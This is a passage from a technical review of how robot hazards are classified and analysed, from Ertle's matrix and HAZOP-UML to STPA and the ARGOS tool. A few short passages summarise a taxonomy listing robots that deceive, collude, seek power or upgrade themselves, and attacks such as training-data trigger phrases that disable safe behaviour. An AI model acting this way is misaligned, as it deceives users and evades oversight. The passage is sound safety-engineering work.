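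Dogramadzi and colleagues divide a robot's tasks into mission and non-mission tasks. Mission tasks are the ones the robot exists to do, which for their robot waiter are taking an order, fetching the drink and delivering it. Non-mission tasks are everything else it must do to stay operational and prevent accidents, such as coping with broken glass on the floor or a child who runs across its path. These encounters are foreseeable but not expected on most trips.

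Engineers design non-mission encounters out of a fenced robot cell or leave them to a human supervisor, but a robot waiter has to deal with them itself. Dogramadzi and colleagues propose measuring a robot's autonomy roughly by the number of such encounters it handles without human help or a prepared environment. They suspect that non-mission tasks make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot must be able to do. This is a plausible guess, which they reached while discussing one partly designed robot.

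To find the non-mission encounters, they sort everything around the robot into three categories:

1. Features of the environment, such as floors, doorsteps and temperature.

2. Obstacles and simple objects, which they divide by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and then by whether a solid object moves or can be moved.

3. Agents, meaning things that move with a purpose: automatic machines, other robots, animals and humans.

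Everything fits into exactly one category, because the definitions exclude each other and the first category includes a heading for "other" features. Dogramadzi and colleagues admit that the choice of categories is arbitrary. Classifying things by colour would also cover everything, but it would be much less useful.

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, deals with harm from a function that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera system that fails to recognize an overturned lorry. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous area by improving the design, and the unknown hazardous area by searching for scenarios they had not considered. Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, but a manufacturer can estimate from trials how often its product encounters them.

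*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these classifications, which covers robots that take instructions in ordinary language and attempt almost any task. It divides the hazards into three groups: contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

Contextual hazards depend on the situation as well as on the physical state of the robot. Some concern physical safety, which means staying out of a defined set of states, such as all positions in which the arm hits somebody. Others concern semantic safety, which depends on what things are and what people do with them. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to somebody with an allergy, give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a space heater. Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list all such constraints. They also see no sharp boundary between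 physical and semantic safety. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context and the harm tends to come later, as a blanket may lie on a heater for some time before it catches fire.

Misalignment means that the robot's behaviour violates the values of its users or of society, although the user meant no harm. The robot may choose a wrong plan, such as switching off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. It may carry out a good plan badly, such as crushing a bag of crisps while picking it up. It may also produce a sensible plan and then do something else. Sinha and colleagues also include in this group robots that seem unsafe to people, rude gestures, the pursuit of power, deception, and collusion between robots.

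Adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack a robot. A user may test what the robot will agree to do, or may deliberately use it as a weapon. An attacker may plant a phrase in the training data that later switches off safe behaviour, or edit a warning sign out of the camera images. This category also includes spying through the robot's cameras and microphones.

The groups overlap. Sinha and colleagues present a kitchen-cleaning robot that mixes bleach with ammonia as a failure to understand what the user wants, but it is equally a failure of semantic safety. The example also fits poorly into Ertle's five classes, which treat the source as already present, because the poisonous gas does not exist until the robot combines the two liquids. Ertle does mention that chemical reactions can create a new source.

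Sinha and colleagues deliberately discuss hypothetical robots. The work they cite on deception and collusion mostly concerns language models, and they invented their examples of robots that hide dirt under a rug or try to upgrade their own computers. Their classification helps a maker decide which hazards to look for, but it gives no reason to think that collusion is as likely as damage such as a burnt blanket.

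*Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction*, by Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues, classifies the hazards of collaborative factory robots, which share a workspace with trained staff. The human-related hazards are collision, crushing and trapping, psychological strain, and poor ergonomics. The system-specific hazards are malfunctions, sensor errors, and failures to synchronize the robot with the worker. The first category contains mostly injuries and the second contains causes, so a collision caused by a faulty sensor belongs in both. The paper gives ways to detect and reduce each hazard, such as force sensors and emergency stops for collisions, or rest breaks for fatigue. It mentions objects mainly as parts that the robot drops or mishandles.

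### One bowl under six classifications

An example makes the differences easier to see. A robot with no faults puts a plastic bowl on a hot plate while clearing the dishes.

| Classification | Where the bowl belongs | What an assessor would notice | What an assessor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ertle | Object-originated and robot-caused | A slower, weaker arm would not help | Why the robot chose the stove |
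| ISO 13482 | Incorrect autonomous decision | A robot without faults can still cause harm | The stove, which the heading does not mention |
| Dogramadzi and colleagues | Non-mission encounter with a stationary object | The stove is in the room, though not in the task | The heat, and the combination with plastic |
| ISO 21448 | Unknown and hazardous until somebody thinks of it | The first list of hazards may not contain it | Where to look for it |
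| Sinha and colleagues | Contextual hazard, semantic safety | The danger depends on what the two objects are | That the stove, not the robot, supplies the energy |
| Manjunath and colleagues | No good place; perhaps a mishandled part | Very little | Nearly everything |

An assessor using the categories of Dogramadzi and colleagues would come close to finding the hazard. The assessor would list the stove among the kitchen's surfaces and immovable objects, but the categories cover shape, movement and purpose, not temperature. The assessor would also consider how the stove might interact with the robot, not with the bowl, which is listed separately among the movable objects. A classification can therefore include every object in the house without prompting anyone to consider how two of them might interact.

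The bowl scenario moves across the ISO 21448 grid over time. In this grid, "known" means known to the developers, not to the robot. The scenario starts as unknown and hazardous, becomes known and hazardous once an engineer thinks of it, and is known and no longer hazardous after the maker has added a rule and tested it. The first move comes from a change in the developers' knowledge and the second from a change in the robot's behaviour, while the physical arrangement stays the same.

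Suppose now that a teenager tells the robot to put the bowl on the hot plate, to see what happens. Sinha and colleagues class this as misuse by an adversarial actor, which calls for different protection because the robot has to refuse an instruction. Ertle's scheme allows only one initiator, but this accident has two, the robot and the teenager. If the robot counts as the initiator, the hazard stays in the same class as before and the description omits the teenager. If the teenager does, the source is an object and the initiator a human, a pair that Ertle excludes because it involves no robot.

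### Fright and omission

Psychological harm does not clearly fit any of the five classes. Suppose a robot frightens a man by carrying a knife past him at a safe distance. Ertle's sources are kinds of energy, and none has reached the man. Sinha and colleagues would class his fright as misalignment. They note that people feel unsafe with a robot whose movements they cannot predict. Manjunath and colleagues consider a slower effect, the mental fatigue of working for hours beside a machine that never gets tired.

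Fatigue can harm workers whatever they think of the robot. Feeling unsafe is harder to interpret because it can change while the robot stays the same. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* describes an escape-room experiment by Dong and Jeon in which happy participants rated the robot as safer, while angry ones complied more with its instructions. It also reports a study by Tobis and colleagues in which older people thought better of a robot after meeting it than after seeing photographs. Makers have good reasons to measure such feelings, but the ratings are a poor measure of how likely the robot is to hurt somebody.

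Fright can also lead to an ordinary injury. If the frightened man drops a pan of hot oil, the oil burns him. Ertle attributes objects to the person handling them, so this hazard is human-originated and robot-caused, like the car at the crossing. An assessor who associates this class only with dangerous drivers and criminals will overlook such hazards.

Harm by omission is harder to classify. For example, a robot enters a kitchen where its owner has put a plastic bowl on a hot plate. The robot washes up but leaves the bowl where it is, and the kitchen burns. The source is an object and the initiator is a human, so Ertle would again exclude the case as unrelated to the robot.

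That is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but less so for a robot that looks after a grandfather with dementia, because part of its job is to keep him from starting a fire. Dogramadzi and colleagues count any task that prevents a hazard or reduces its risk as a non-mission task. Read broadly, this would include taking the bowl off the plate and many other helpful actions, and the maker would have to decide which of them the robot should perform.

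The maker cannot avoid this decision by making the robot cautious. Ertle proposes a rule that keeps the robot from bringing mains appliances near water. A robot that applies it strictly will not touch the hairdryer beside the bath, so it cannot drop it in, but a child may still knock it in. Whether it is more dangerous to move the hairdryer or leave it depends on how often the gripper slips and how soon a person would move the hairdryer. A classification that leaves out omissions includes only the risk that the robot drops it.

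### Several robots

Ertle assumes for simplicity that the home contains one robot. If the car that the robot crossing guard overlooks is driverless, the source of the hazard (the car) and its initiator (the crossing guard) are both robots, so the hazard falls into the same class as the knife. But the definition of that class describes a single machine that both holds the energy and releases it. The crossing guard and the car probably come from different makers, and each maker could fully analyze its own product without identifying the potential accident.

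Two household robots can produce a similar problem. One puts the plastic bowl on a cold stove plate, which is harmless, and ten minutes later the other turns the plate on to cook. A rule about hot stoves does not prevent this unless the second robot checks what is on the plate.

Sinha and colleagues include a category for collusion, in which robots coordinate deceptively. The two kitchen robots are hazardous because they do not coordinate, so an assessor would have to place them under contextual hazards. Dogramadzi and colleagues list other robots among the agents in the surroundings, so an assessor using their list would have to consider the second robot, but not the bowl that the first one left behind.

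### Learning as a cause

Learning does not add a sixth class, because it can cause hazards in all five:

- A robot that learned to move quickly with empty hands may do the same with a knife.
- A user may teach a robot to reach across the bath for the soap, and so bring it under the shower.
- A type of reflection that was missing from the training images may confuse the robot and send its arm in the wrong direction.
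- A crossing guard may overlook a vehicle because it resembles nothing in its training data.
- A robot that practised only in kitchens with cold stoves may have learned that a stove top is a convenient place for dishes.

The five classes group hazards by where the energy came from and who or what released it. They leave out why it was released, which for a learning robot can depend on what it learned. In Ericson's original theory, an assessor traces each part of the triangle to categories of cause, such as hardware, software, environment or interfaces, and then to specific causes. Ertle replaces those categories with robot, human and object, so an assessor who uses his classes still has to look for the specific cause. For a learning robot, that search includes the training.

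An engineer can find a wrong line in a program and correct it. If a hazard comes from the training instead, the maker may have to collect new data, retrain the robot and then check unrelated behaviour, since retraining can change that too. Sinha and colleagues note that developers mostly collect and release expert demonstrations in which everything went well, so a robot trained on these has hardly seen a dangerous outcome. But adding dangerous outcomes to the data may mean putting people and robots in danger to record them.

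Learning during use can also change where a scenario falls on the ISO 21448 grid. If the owner shows the robot a new way of stacking dishes, a scenario that the maker had tested and found safe becomes unknown again, even though nothing new has appeared in the kitchen.

### Which hazards researchers study

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* gives an idea of how research on humanoids is divided among the hazards. It reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, selected from 3,973 records found in three scientific databases. Ten of the studies date from 2021 and 50 from 2025, although the last search was in early October 2025.

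The largest share of studies concerns physical safety, followed by ethics and society. Fewer studies deal with cybersecurity and software reliability, or with standards and regulation. Under physical safety, the reviewers describe research on avoiding or softening collisions and on handling faults and falls. In nearly all of this research, the robot's own body is the source of the harm. This is often true in the cybersecurity studies too, but there a person initiates the harm, as when an attacker tampers with a software update and disables collision avoidance.

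Hazards from handled objects hardly appear in the review. One of the closest studies, by Altan and Sariel, presents a system that combines vision, sound and the robot's sense of its own joints to detect failures in manipulation tasks, such as dropping an object. The reviewers classify this study under software reliability. Such a system would probably not react to the bowl on the hot plate, because the robot put the bowl down exactly as planned.

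The review's scope is too narrow to show that roboticists in general ignore these hazards. The reviewers excluded studies without a humanoid, work from before 2021, and anything companies have not made public. They also chose their four research questions before screening the papers, and the question behind the physical safety category was about hardware and control. Research on handled objects may exist elsewhere. For example, Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by Sermanet and colleagues on rules and tests for semantic safety in robots.

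The number of papers on a hazard is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Researchers may study collisions because a heavy humanoid can badly injure somebody, or because collisions are easier to put into equations. Sinha and colleagues attribute decades of progress on physical safety to its simple mathematical form, which semantic safety lacks.

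## Case studies of hazard analysis before a robot is used

Even with a classification, analysts still have to find the hazards of a particular robot. They usually use guidewords, short prompts such as "omission" or "late" that they apply in turn to every part of a design. Dogramadzi and colleagues tried an existing set of guidewords on their robot waiter in six sessions between April and June 2011, and decided to develop their own method because of the results.

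### Guidewords for the robot waiter

The team analysed each of the waiter's tasks using the six guidewords of SHARD, a method from the University of York for analysing software. "Omission" means that a function does not happen when it should, and "commission" means that it happens when it should not. "Early" and "late" are timing errors. A "coarse" error is a value outside the permitted range, and a "subtle" error is a wrong value that looks valid.

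For the task of picking up a drink, the team considered a gripper that holds the cup too loosely and spills the drink. They recommended a pressure sensor independent of the main controller. They also considered a storage door that fails to open, which would make the arm smash into it and might leave sharp pieces on the floor. The researchers did the analysis themselves. They covered only some of the tasks because the method is slow.

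These findings are useful, but the discussions kept drifting away from the guidewords. For example, if a motor fault made the robot cross the room too fast, it might knock over a chair or a child, and the team could not judge the severity without knowing which. The guidewords concerned the robot's internal functions, so the method did not prompt the team to consider who or what the robot might hit. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a neatly completed table of this kind could convince a manufacturer that the assessment is complete when it is not.

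### Environmental hazard analysis

Their own method, environmental hazard analysis, begins with the surroundings:

1. The analysts list the features, objects and agents that the robot may meet, whether or not its task involves them.
2. For each one, they write down what the robot should normally do about it, such as approach it, pass it or avoid it.
3. They consider how this interaction could fail, using keywords such as "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction".
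4. They record the consequences and propose safety measures, which become requirements for the design.

People other than the inventors first used the method at a workshop in September 2011. Four participants spent less than two hours analysing the robot waiter. They considered spilt liquid and broken glass, on which the robot might slip and fall, and a doorstep that might tip it onto somebody. They also noticed that a slipping wheel would make the robot lose track of its position. However, they needed help from the researchers to complete the form, and they ignored one column because they found it hard to fill in.

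Another exercise at the workshop concerned a robot that helps rescuers search collapsed buildings. The participants, who had no earlier training in hazard analysis, considered burning rooms and vertical drops. If the robot drove over an edge, it could land on people below. They proposed remedies including hooks, an explosive bolt to anchor the robot, and a long body with most of its weight in the middle. Nobody on the rescue project knew enough about search and rescue to judge confidently whether the list of hazards was good.

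The most extensive trial was a master's student's 2012 project on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home while they rest a hand on top of it. The student listed things that might surround the robot, including guide dogs, spilt marbles, salty sea air and children who play with it. The student considered that the robot might mistake the staircase for a wall or fall down it, and proposed measures including a sensor pointing at the floor and a baby gate. They compiled the list by brainstorming, without surveying a care home, and analysed only some of the items.

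The student also listed cookers, but as sources of chemicals and smells. The student didn't mention heat, which may not matter for a guide robot that carries nothing.

Participants said that the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. This is encouraging, but it is an impression from short sessions. The waiter is the only robot analysed with both methods, and the two teams differed in size, experience and time, so it is unclear how many of the new hazards came from the new guidewords. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect the method to suffice only for fairly simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places. With more tasks and places, there are too many possible encounters to list by hand.

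### HAZOP-UML

Another way to adapt guidewords is to apply them to interactions between a robot and a person. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. An analyst combines a quantity with a guideword. For example, "temperature" and "more" give a temperature that is too high. A robot has no obvious list of such quantities. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, takes them from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and other systems.

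One case study is MIRAS, a motorized walker that helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. The analyst first describes each use of the robot by the conditions that should hold before, during and after it. Standing up has nine conditions, including that the robot should be in front of the patient beforehand and that the patient should hold both handles throughout. The analyst then combines each condition with six guidewords, such as "no", which gives 9 × 6 = 54 possible deviations for standing up. Combining "the robot is in front of the patient" with "no" describes a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall.

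A second type of diagram shows the order of events between person and robot, such as the patient gripping the handles and pulling on them to start the lift. "More" could mean that the patient pulls harder than intended, and "late" that the robot responds after the patient has already begun to rise. For each deviation that makes sense, the analyst records the effects, severity, possible causes and recommendations. One recommendation for MIRAS was that the robot regularly send a signal to the medical staff's control panel, with an alarm if the signal stops.

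Guiochet reports three studies. The table adds together his figures for the two types of diagram.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Mobile arm in workshops and factories | Walker for patients | Mobile arm carrying boxes of parts in a factory |
| Analyst | Engineer | Postdoctoral researcher | PhD student |
| Deviations examined | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
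| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

The method takes little labor. In each study, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month, another member of the laboratory revised it, and experts on the robot and its use checked the results. But the results seem to depend heavily on the analyst. The two factory robots are similar, yet the PHRIENDS analyst found a meaning for 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst for only 6%. The SAPHARI analyst still identified more hazards.

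For MIRAS, HAZOP-UML can also be compared with a preliminary hazard analysis that a safety analyst and robotics experts had carried out in a workshop. HAZOP-UML found all the hazards from the workshop and some new ones, including the danger that the robot gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This comparison is better evidence than participants' opinions, although working through hundreds of deviations may reveal more hazards simply because it takes longer than a workshop.

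The diagrams show the people who use the robot but little of the room around them. Guiochet acknowledges that they leave out conditions such as the level of light. He also excludes hazards such as electrocution and explosion because machine standards already cover them. Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed earlier published results for the MIRAS walker and found that they included no hazards from things in the room unrelated to the walker's task. A diagram of a patient standing up would not show a handbag on the floor, so an analyst needs both methods.

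HAZOP-UML can be used for robots that learn, within limits. Its diagrams treat the robot as a whole, without its internal parts, so an analyst can apply the guidewords even if a neural network controls the robot. The analyst only needs to know what the robot and the person are supposed to do. This is reasonable for a walker with a few uses, but difficult for a household robot that learns new ones.

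### Ertle's hazard matrix

Neither method prompts an analyst to consider combinations of objects, such as the plastic bowl that burns on the stove. Ertle designed his hazard matrix to do this. It has a column for every object the robot may pick up and a row for every object in its surroundings. Each cell represents a held object near a surrounding one.

Every cell starts with a cross, which the analyst removes only after looking for a hazard and finding none, so an unexamined cell still counts as dangerous. For each remaining cross, the analyst describes the possible accidents and their general cause. Finally, the analyst estimates the risks and decides which need a safety measure.

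The example matrix below pairs three objects the robot holds with three surrounding objects. Three of its five hazards are Ertle's examples (bowl and stove, watering can and plug, mug and person), and the other two follow from the causes he gives. The matrix leaves out collisions and wet floors.

| | Plastic salad bowl | Full plastic watering can | Mug of hot coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot stove | Toxic fumes, fire | Toxic fumes, fire | None |
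| Power plug | None | Electric shock | Electric shock |
| Person | None | None | Scalding |

Five of the nine cells contain hazards, but they have only three causes: plastic near strong heat, liquid near mains voltage, and hot liquid near a person. Ertle turns each cause into a rule about object properties, which the robot can use to assess risks while it works. The rule about plastic and heat then applies to any new object that the maker labels as plastic.

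The estimated risk is a likelihood level from 1 to 16 multiplied by a consequence level from 1 to 1,000. The bowl on the stove scores 8 × 100 = 800 for poisoning by fumes and 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 for a house fire. Scores above 1,000 are unacceptable, and those from 101 to 1,000 are undesirable and call for some reduction. An accident that could kill has a consequence level of 1,000, so it scores at least 1,000 even if the analyst considers it almost incredible. The scores can therefore help a maker decide which deadly hazards to deal with first, but the maker cannot use them to justify ignoring any of those hazards.

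The main difficulty is the size of the matrix. With $h$ types of held object and $e$ types of surrounding object, there are $he$ cells. If every object can be in one of $k$ states, such as hot or cold, there are $k^2he$. If the analyst instead considers each held object together with two different surrounding types, the number of combinations is

$$h\cdot\frac{e(e-1)}{2}.$$

| Types held and types around | Pairs | Pairs with two states per object | One held object and two around it |
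|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 400 | 450 |
| 50 and 50 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 61,250 |
| 200 and 200 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 3,980,000 |

At one minute per cell, the 40,000 pairs would take one person about 17 working weeks, which is tedious but feasible for a company. The combinations of three would take about 33 years. Some of them are important because a hazard may arise only when all three objects are present. A jug of water is harmless beside a pan of cold oil, and fairly harmless beside a hot stove with no pan on it. But if the robot pours the water into the pan while the oil is hot, burning oil may spray across the kitchen.

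Ertle reduces the work by grouping objects into categories. With 20 categories on each side instead of 200 types, there are 400 pairs to check. However, a category such as "tableware" contains both metal and plastic bowls, and an analyst who pictures a metal bowl may delete the cross for the stove. For his worked examples, Ertle chose objects whose dangers he already knew. They show how the procedure works, but not how many hazards another analyst would find with it.

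### Unsafe control actions

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from commands. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, developed it because accidents can happen without any broken part. The analyst names the harms to prevent and the conditions that lead to them, then draws who or what controls the system, with the commands going one way and the feedback coming back. Each command can be unsafe in four ways:

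- The controller does not give it when safety requires it.
- The controller gives it in a situation where it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller ends it too soon or continues it for too long.

The analyst then looks for reasons why a controller might do this, including a mistaken picture of the world.

A robot with a learned controller might be used to clear dishes. The command "let go of the bowl" is unsafe if the controller gives it while the bowl is above a hot plate, or before the bowl is resting on anything. The robot could let go above a hot plate if it had trained only in kitchens with cold stoves.

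STPA is particularly useful for learning robots because it also treats the people who shape the robot's behaviour as controllers, so an analyst can include training and updates in the same diagram as the arm. For example, the maker's command "release the new model" is unsafe if it comes before the tests are complete. An owner who teaches the robot to stack bowls also gives it a command, and this command is unsafe if the owner demonstrates the movement on the stove.

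Finding the causes of hazards is harder with learning robots than with ordinary software. Engineers cannot inspect a neural network to see what it treats as a safe surface, so they have to think of mistakes it might make and test for them.

The dish-clearing example illustrates the procedure but does not show how many hazards analysts would find with STPA in a real learning robot. Dogramadzi and colleagues thought that STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, might help analysts find encounters unrelated to the robot's task, but they left this for future work.

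### Open instructions and language models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGOS* that a robot that accepts any spoken instruction can be given an effectively infinite number of them, so no team can start from a list of its functions and go through them one by one. They make the same objection to earlier systems that use language models to help with hazard analysis, such as Aegis and Co-Hazard Analysis, which they say typically start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift".

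The objection applies most to HAZOP-UML, which needs a diagram of each use, and less to environmental hazard analysis and Ertle's matrix, which start from things in the surroundings. Even so, the workshop participants found they needed a general idea of the robot's task to know which surroundings to consider.

Chen and colleagues' system, ARGOS, analyses the properties of whatever an instruction mentions. It starts from a short scenario, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. A program picks out the important terms, here the child and the delivery, and looks up their properties in rules that experts wrote in advance. A child is unpredictable and can dart sideways, and a delivery needs a steady grip. ARGOS then uses a language model to work out how up to three such factors could combine to cause harm.

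In the soup scenario, the model identified the hazard that an emergency stop to avoid the child could throw hot soup over the child. ARGOS then combined this hazard with the robot's capabilities and relevant safety standards to write a requirement that the robot limit its braking when it carries something hot, even if a collision is possible. Braking hard to avoid a collision conflicts with limiting braking to avoid a spill, and an analyst who considered the collision and the soup separately would miss this conflict.

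To test ARGOS, Chen and colleagues expanded 48 such scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared it with a plain prompt to the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and with a prompt that made the model reason through the physics step by step. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the results out of ten. Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems also scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the scores in this sample for "long-tail risk", which is how well a scenario uncovers rare or hidden hazards.

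| Method | Gemini's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

Gemini and the human reviewers both scored ARGOS highest, but its lead over the plain prompt was 2.32 points with Gemini and 0.83 with the reviewers. The reviewers' scores had standard deviations above 2 points within each method, so their smaller lead is only modest evidence that ARGOS is better. Gemini and the reviewers also rated the step-by-step prompt differently. For a delivery of hot water, that prompt had produced six variations on the risk of slipping, which the reviewers dismissed as "Correct Nonsense".

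This disagreement is a reason to be careful with the scores for the written requirements, which came from Gemini alone. The full ARGOS system scored 7.97 overall and the plain prompt 7.38. ARGOS scored 7.85 without the safety standards, and 7.28 with the standards but without the list of properties. If Gemini's judgement is sound, nearly all of the improvement came from the list of properties.

Those properties come from a finite list that people wrote, so a list of properties replaces the list of functions. This is an improvement because one entry can apply to many instructions, as Ertle's rule about plastic and heat does. In one test, a robot handled a rose near a balloon. The plain prompt led to a speed limit, although a thorn can burst a balloon at any speed. ARGOS looked up the thorns and limited the gripper's force instead. If an object's dangerous property is not on the list, the analysis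 depends on the language model's own knowledge.

The scenarios also made the task easier, because Chen and colleagues built them around vulnerable people, hazardous places and risky objects. The scenario with the hot soup and the child, for example, already mentions the sources of danger. The scores therefore do not show whether ARGOS would notice a hazard that the description leaves out, such as the nearest flat surface being a stove when the robot is told to take the dishes to the sink. The developers of ARGOS intend it to assist human experts, not replace them.

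### Estimating the hazards that everyone missed

None of these studies counted the hazards that the analysts failed to find. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake, and their method would work for hazards under one condition. Suppose that one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 16, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is

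$$\frac{20\times16}{10}=32.$$

Together the teams found 26 hazards, so they missed about six. This estimate holds only if the teams work independently and all hazards are equally hard to think of.

This condition fails in the MIRAS study. HAZOP-UML found every hazard from the workshop, so the formula gives a total of exactly 16, which would mean that the analyst missed nothing. Guiochet, however, says that no single technique can find all the hazards. The analyst and the workshop studied the same robot for the same intended uses, and a hazard that is hard for one to imagine is usually hard for the other. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

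The counts are also unreliable because analysts divide up hazards differently. One may record "the patient falls" as a single hazard, while another may record a fall with a late alarm and a fall caused by the robot as two. Guiochet lists the vagueness of the term "hazard" among the limits of his method. The scores for ARGOS avoid the counting problem, but they cover only the scenarios that the system produced, so a system that missed a hazard would still score well if it described the others well.

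In a stricter test, researchers would give analysts the design of a robot that has already had accidents, withhold the accident reports, and count how many of the accidents the analysts predict. The robot waiter could not have been used in this test, because its designers never planned to build it in full. If the analyst were a language model, the researchers would also have to make sure that its training data did not include the accident reports.

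## Experiments in which robots assess hazards for themselves

An analyst can work out from a robot's design that plastic near strong heat is dangerous, but not where the stove is in a particular kitchen or whether somebody has just used it. In dynamic risk assessment, the robot checks these things itself when it gets there. People still have to supply the knowledge of what is dangerous, which Ertle did with rules derived from his hazard matrix. More recent researchers have tried to get the same knowledge from language models trained on text and images.

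### Dynamic risk assessment

Wardziński's proposal builds on Endsley's idea of situation awareness, which means roughly that one notices what is around, grasps its significance and predicts what will happen next. Ertle turned the proposal into a working program with four steps:

1. The robot recognizes the objects around it and records their positions.
2. It works out which situations its possible actions could lead to, and which situations could follow from those. The result is a network of situations connected by actions.
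3. A separate risk module gives every situation in the network a risk score.
4. The planner looks for the cheapest route through the network to the goal, and counts risk as part of the cost.

The robot can reject a dangerous situation before entering it, whereas a laser scanner at a factory cell responds only when a person is already close.

The risk module uses two lists. One gives the attributes of each object. A bowl of coffee, for example, counts as a hot liquid, a liquid and plastic. The other contains rules, each of which pairs an attribute of the held object with an attribute of something nearby and gives a way to calculate the severity and probability of an accident when both are present. The module multiplies severity by probability for each rule that applies, then adds up the results. Ertle suggests running several copies of the module and comparing their results. This would catch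 a software error in one copy, but not a bad rule, because every copy would contain it.

A robot may also be unsure what it is holding. In one of Ertle's simulations, the robot identified an object as a metal watering can with 90% confidence, a plastic one with 7% and a petrol can with 2%. The program assigned the remaining 1% to an unknown object, which it treated as lethal. This is cautious, but it means that even a harmless mug carries some risk of death in the robot's assessment if poor lighting makes the robot less sure what it is.

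Ertle also wanted the robot to keep its distance from danger, measured in actions instead of metres. He therefore calculated the risk if the robot chose its actions at random. If one of three actions leads to a lethal situation, the risk one action away is 1/3. If one of three actions in the preceding situation leads there, the risk two actions away is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. In general, if $M$ contains the probabilities of moving between situations at random and $R$ lists the risk of each situation, $M^nR$ gives the risk at a distance of $n$ actions.

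Ertle tried this in an arcade game in which a character has to reach an exit past three fields of acid. Each step carries a penalty of 1 plus the risk in percent. With a clearance of one action, the planner chose a nine-step route without risk over a shorter one beside the acid. This version of the game had 23 possible situations. Adding a monster that moves back and forth and an emerald to collect raised the number to 816. A kitchen contains many more movable things than the game, so a household robot could probably examine only part of the network.

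The experiment also showed how much the emerald had to be worth to justify the risk of collecting it. With a clearance of two actions, the best plan had a cost of 22 without the emerald and 111 with it, so the emerald had to be worth at least 89. In a home, somebody would similarly have to decide how much a clean table is worth compared with the chance of a burn.

### Ertle's robot experiment

For a test on a real machine, Ertle used a small wheeled robot in an area divided into 15 × 10 fields. The robot had to drive to a goal and could move to any neighbouring field, including diagonally. Small boxes represented a person, a hot plate, a power plug, a bowl of coffee, cleaning solvent and a gun. An overhead camera read a printed marker on top of each box. The robot could not grip anything, so the experimenter placed a box on it to represent a held object.

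Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and reaching the goal was worth 2. The robot would therefore accept a detour of up to two steps to avoid a total risk of 0.2. The planner also barred every situation with a risk of 0.1 or more, however valuable the goal. Ertle wrote six rules, in which the probability of an accident falls linearly with distance. The last two columns below are calculated from his coefficients, taking each rule alone.

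| Held by the robot | Nearby | Severity | Risk at one field | Where the risk falls below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing needed | Obstacle | 0.02 | 0.015 | Everywhere |
| Hot liquid | Person | 0.1 | 0.10 | Just beyond 1 field |
| Plastic | Extreme heat | 0.15 | 0.12 | At about 2 fields |
| Liquid | High voltage | 0.6 | 0.60 | Just beyond 5 fields |
| Flammable liquid | Extreme heat | 0.7 | 0.70 | Just before 7 fields |
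| Gun | Person | 1 | 0.98 | Nowhere on the grid |

The cleaning solvent is a flammable liquid and the hot plate a source of extreme heat. When the robot carries the solvent at a distance of $d$ fields from the plate, the rule gives

$$\text{risk}=0.7\times(1.1429-0.143d).$$

This is 0.70 at one field, 0.40 at four, 0.20 at six and 0.099 at seven. The robot may therefore come as close as seven fields to the hot plate, but not six. If $d$ is the straight-line distance, a plate near the middle of the grid puts about four-fifths of the 150 fields off limits.

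The coefficients appear to be rounded values of 8/7 and 1/7. With the exact fractions, the risk at seven fields would be exactly 0.1, and the planner would bar those fields too. Whether the robot may go there therefore depends on a rounding error of less than 1%. This hardly matters for a toy robot, but it shows that the numbers are much less precise than they appear.

The robot took the direct path when nothing dangerous was nearby, and drove around a person who was in the middle of the area. While carrying coffee, with both a person and a power plug on the way, it found no acceptable path and stayed where it was. After the experimenter moved the objects, it found one. The robot had only one speed, so it could not slow down to pass the person.

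In the last scene, the robot was carrying the gun and a person was present. The risk exceeded the limit everywhere, ranging from 0.98 at one field from the person to 0.64 at 18 fields. The robot had no command for putting the gun down, so no permitted action was safe. For such cases, Ertle had provided a fallback rule that the robot takes the available action with the lowest risk. The robot therefore drove to the corner farthest from the person.

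That was correct under the rule, but the rule assumes that distance protects people from guns. A person in the room might well prefer a robot that stands still until somebody takes the gun away. Ertle also warns that the fallback can leave a robot stuck in a field whose neighbours are all worse, even if there is a safe field beyond them.

The experiment left out most of what makes a home difficult. The markers and the overhead camera replaced the robot's own perception, and the experimenter replaced the gripper. Ertle chose the probabilities himself instead of measuring how often coffee spills or solvent catches fire. The robot also didn't predict where people would go. It made a new plan about once a second, and a person covers 1.6 m in that time at the walking speed used in the separation formula for factory cells. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can plan around risk scores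 in real time, but it provides no evidence that the scores are right.

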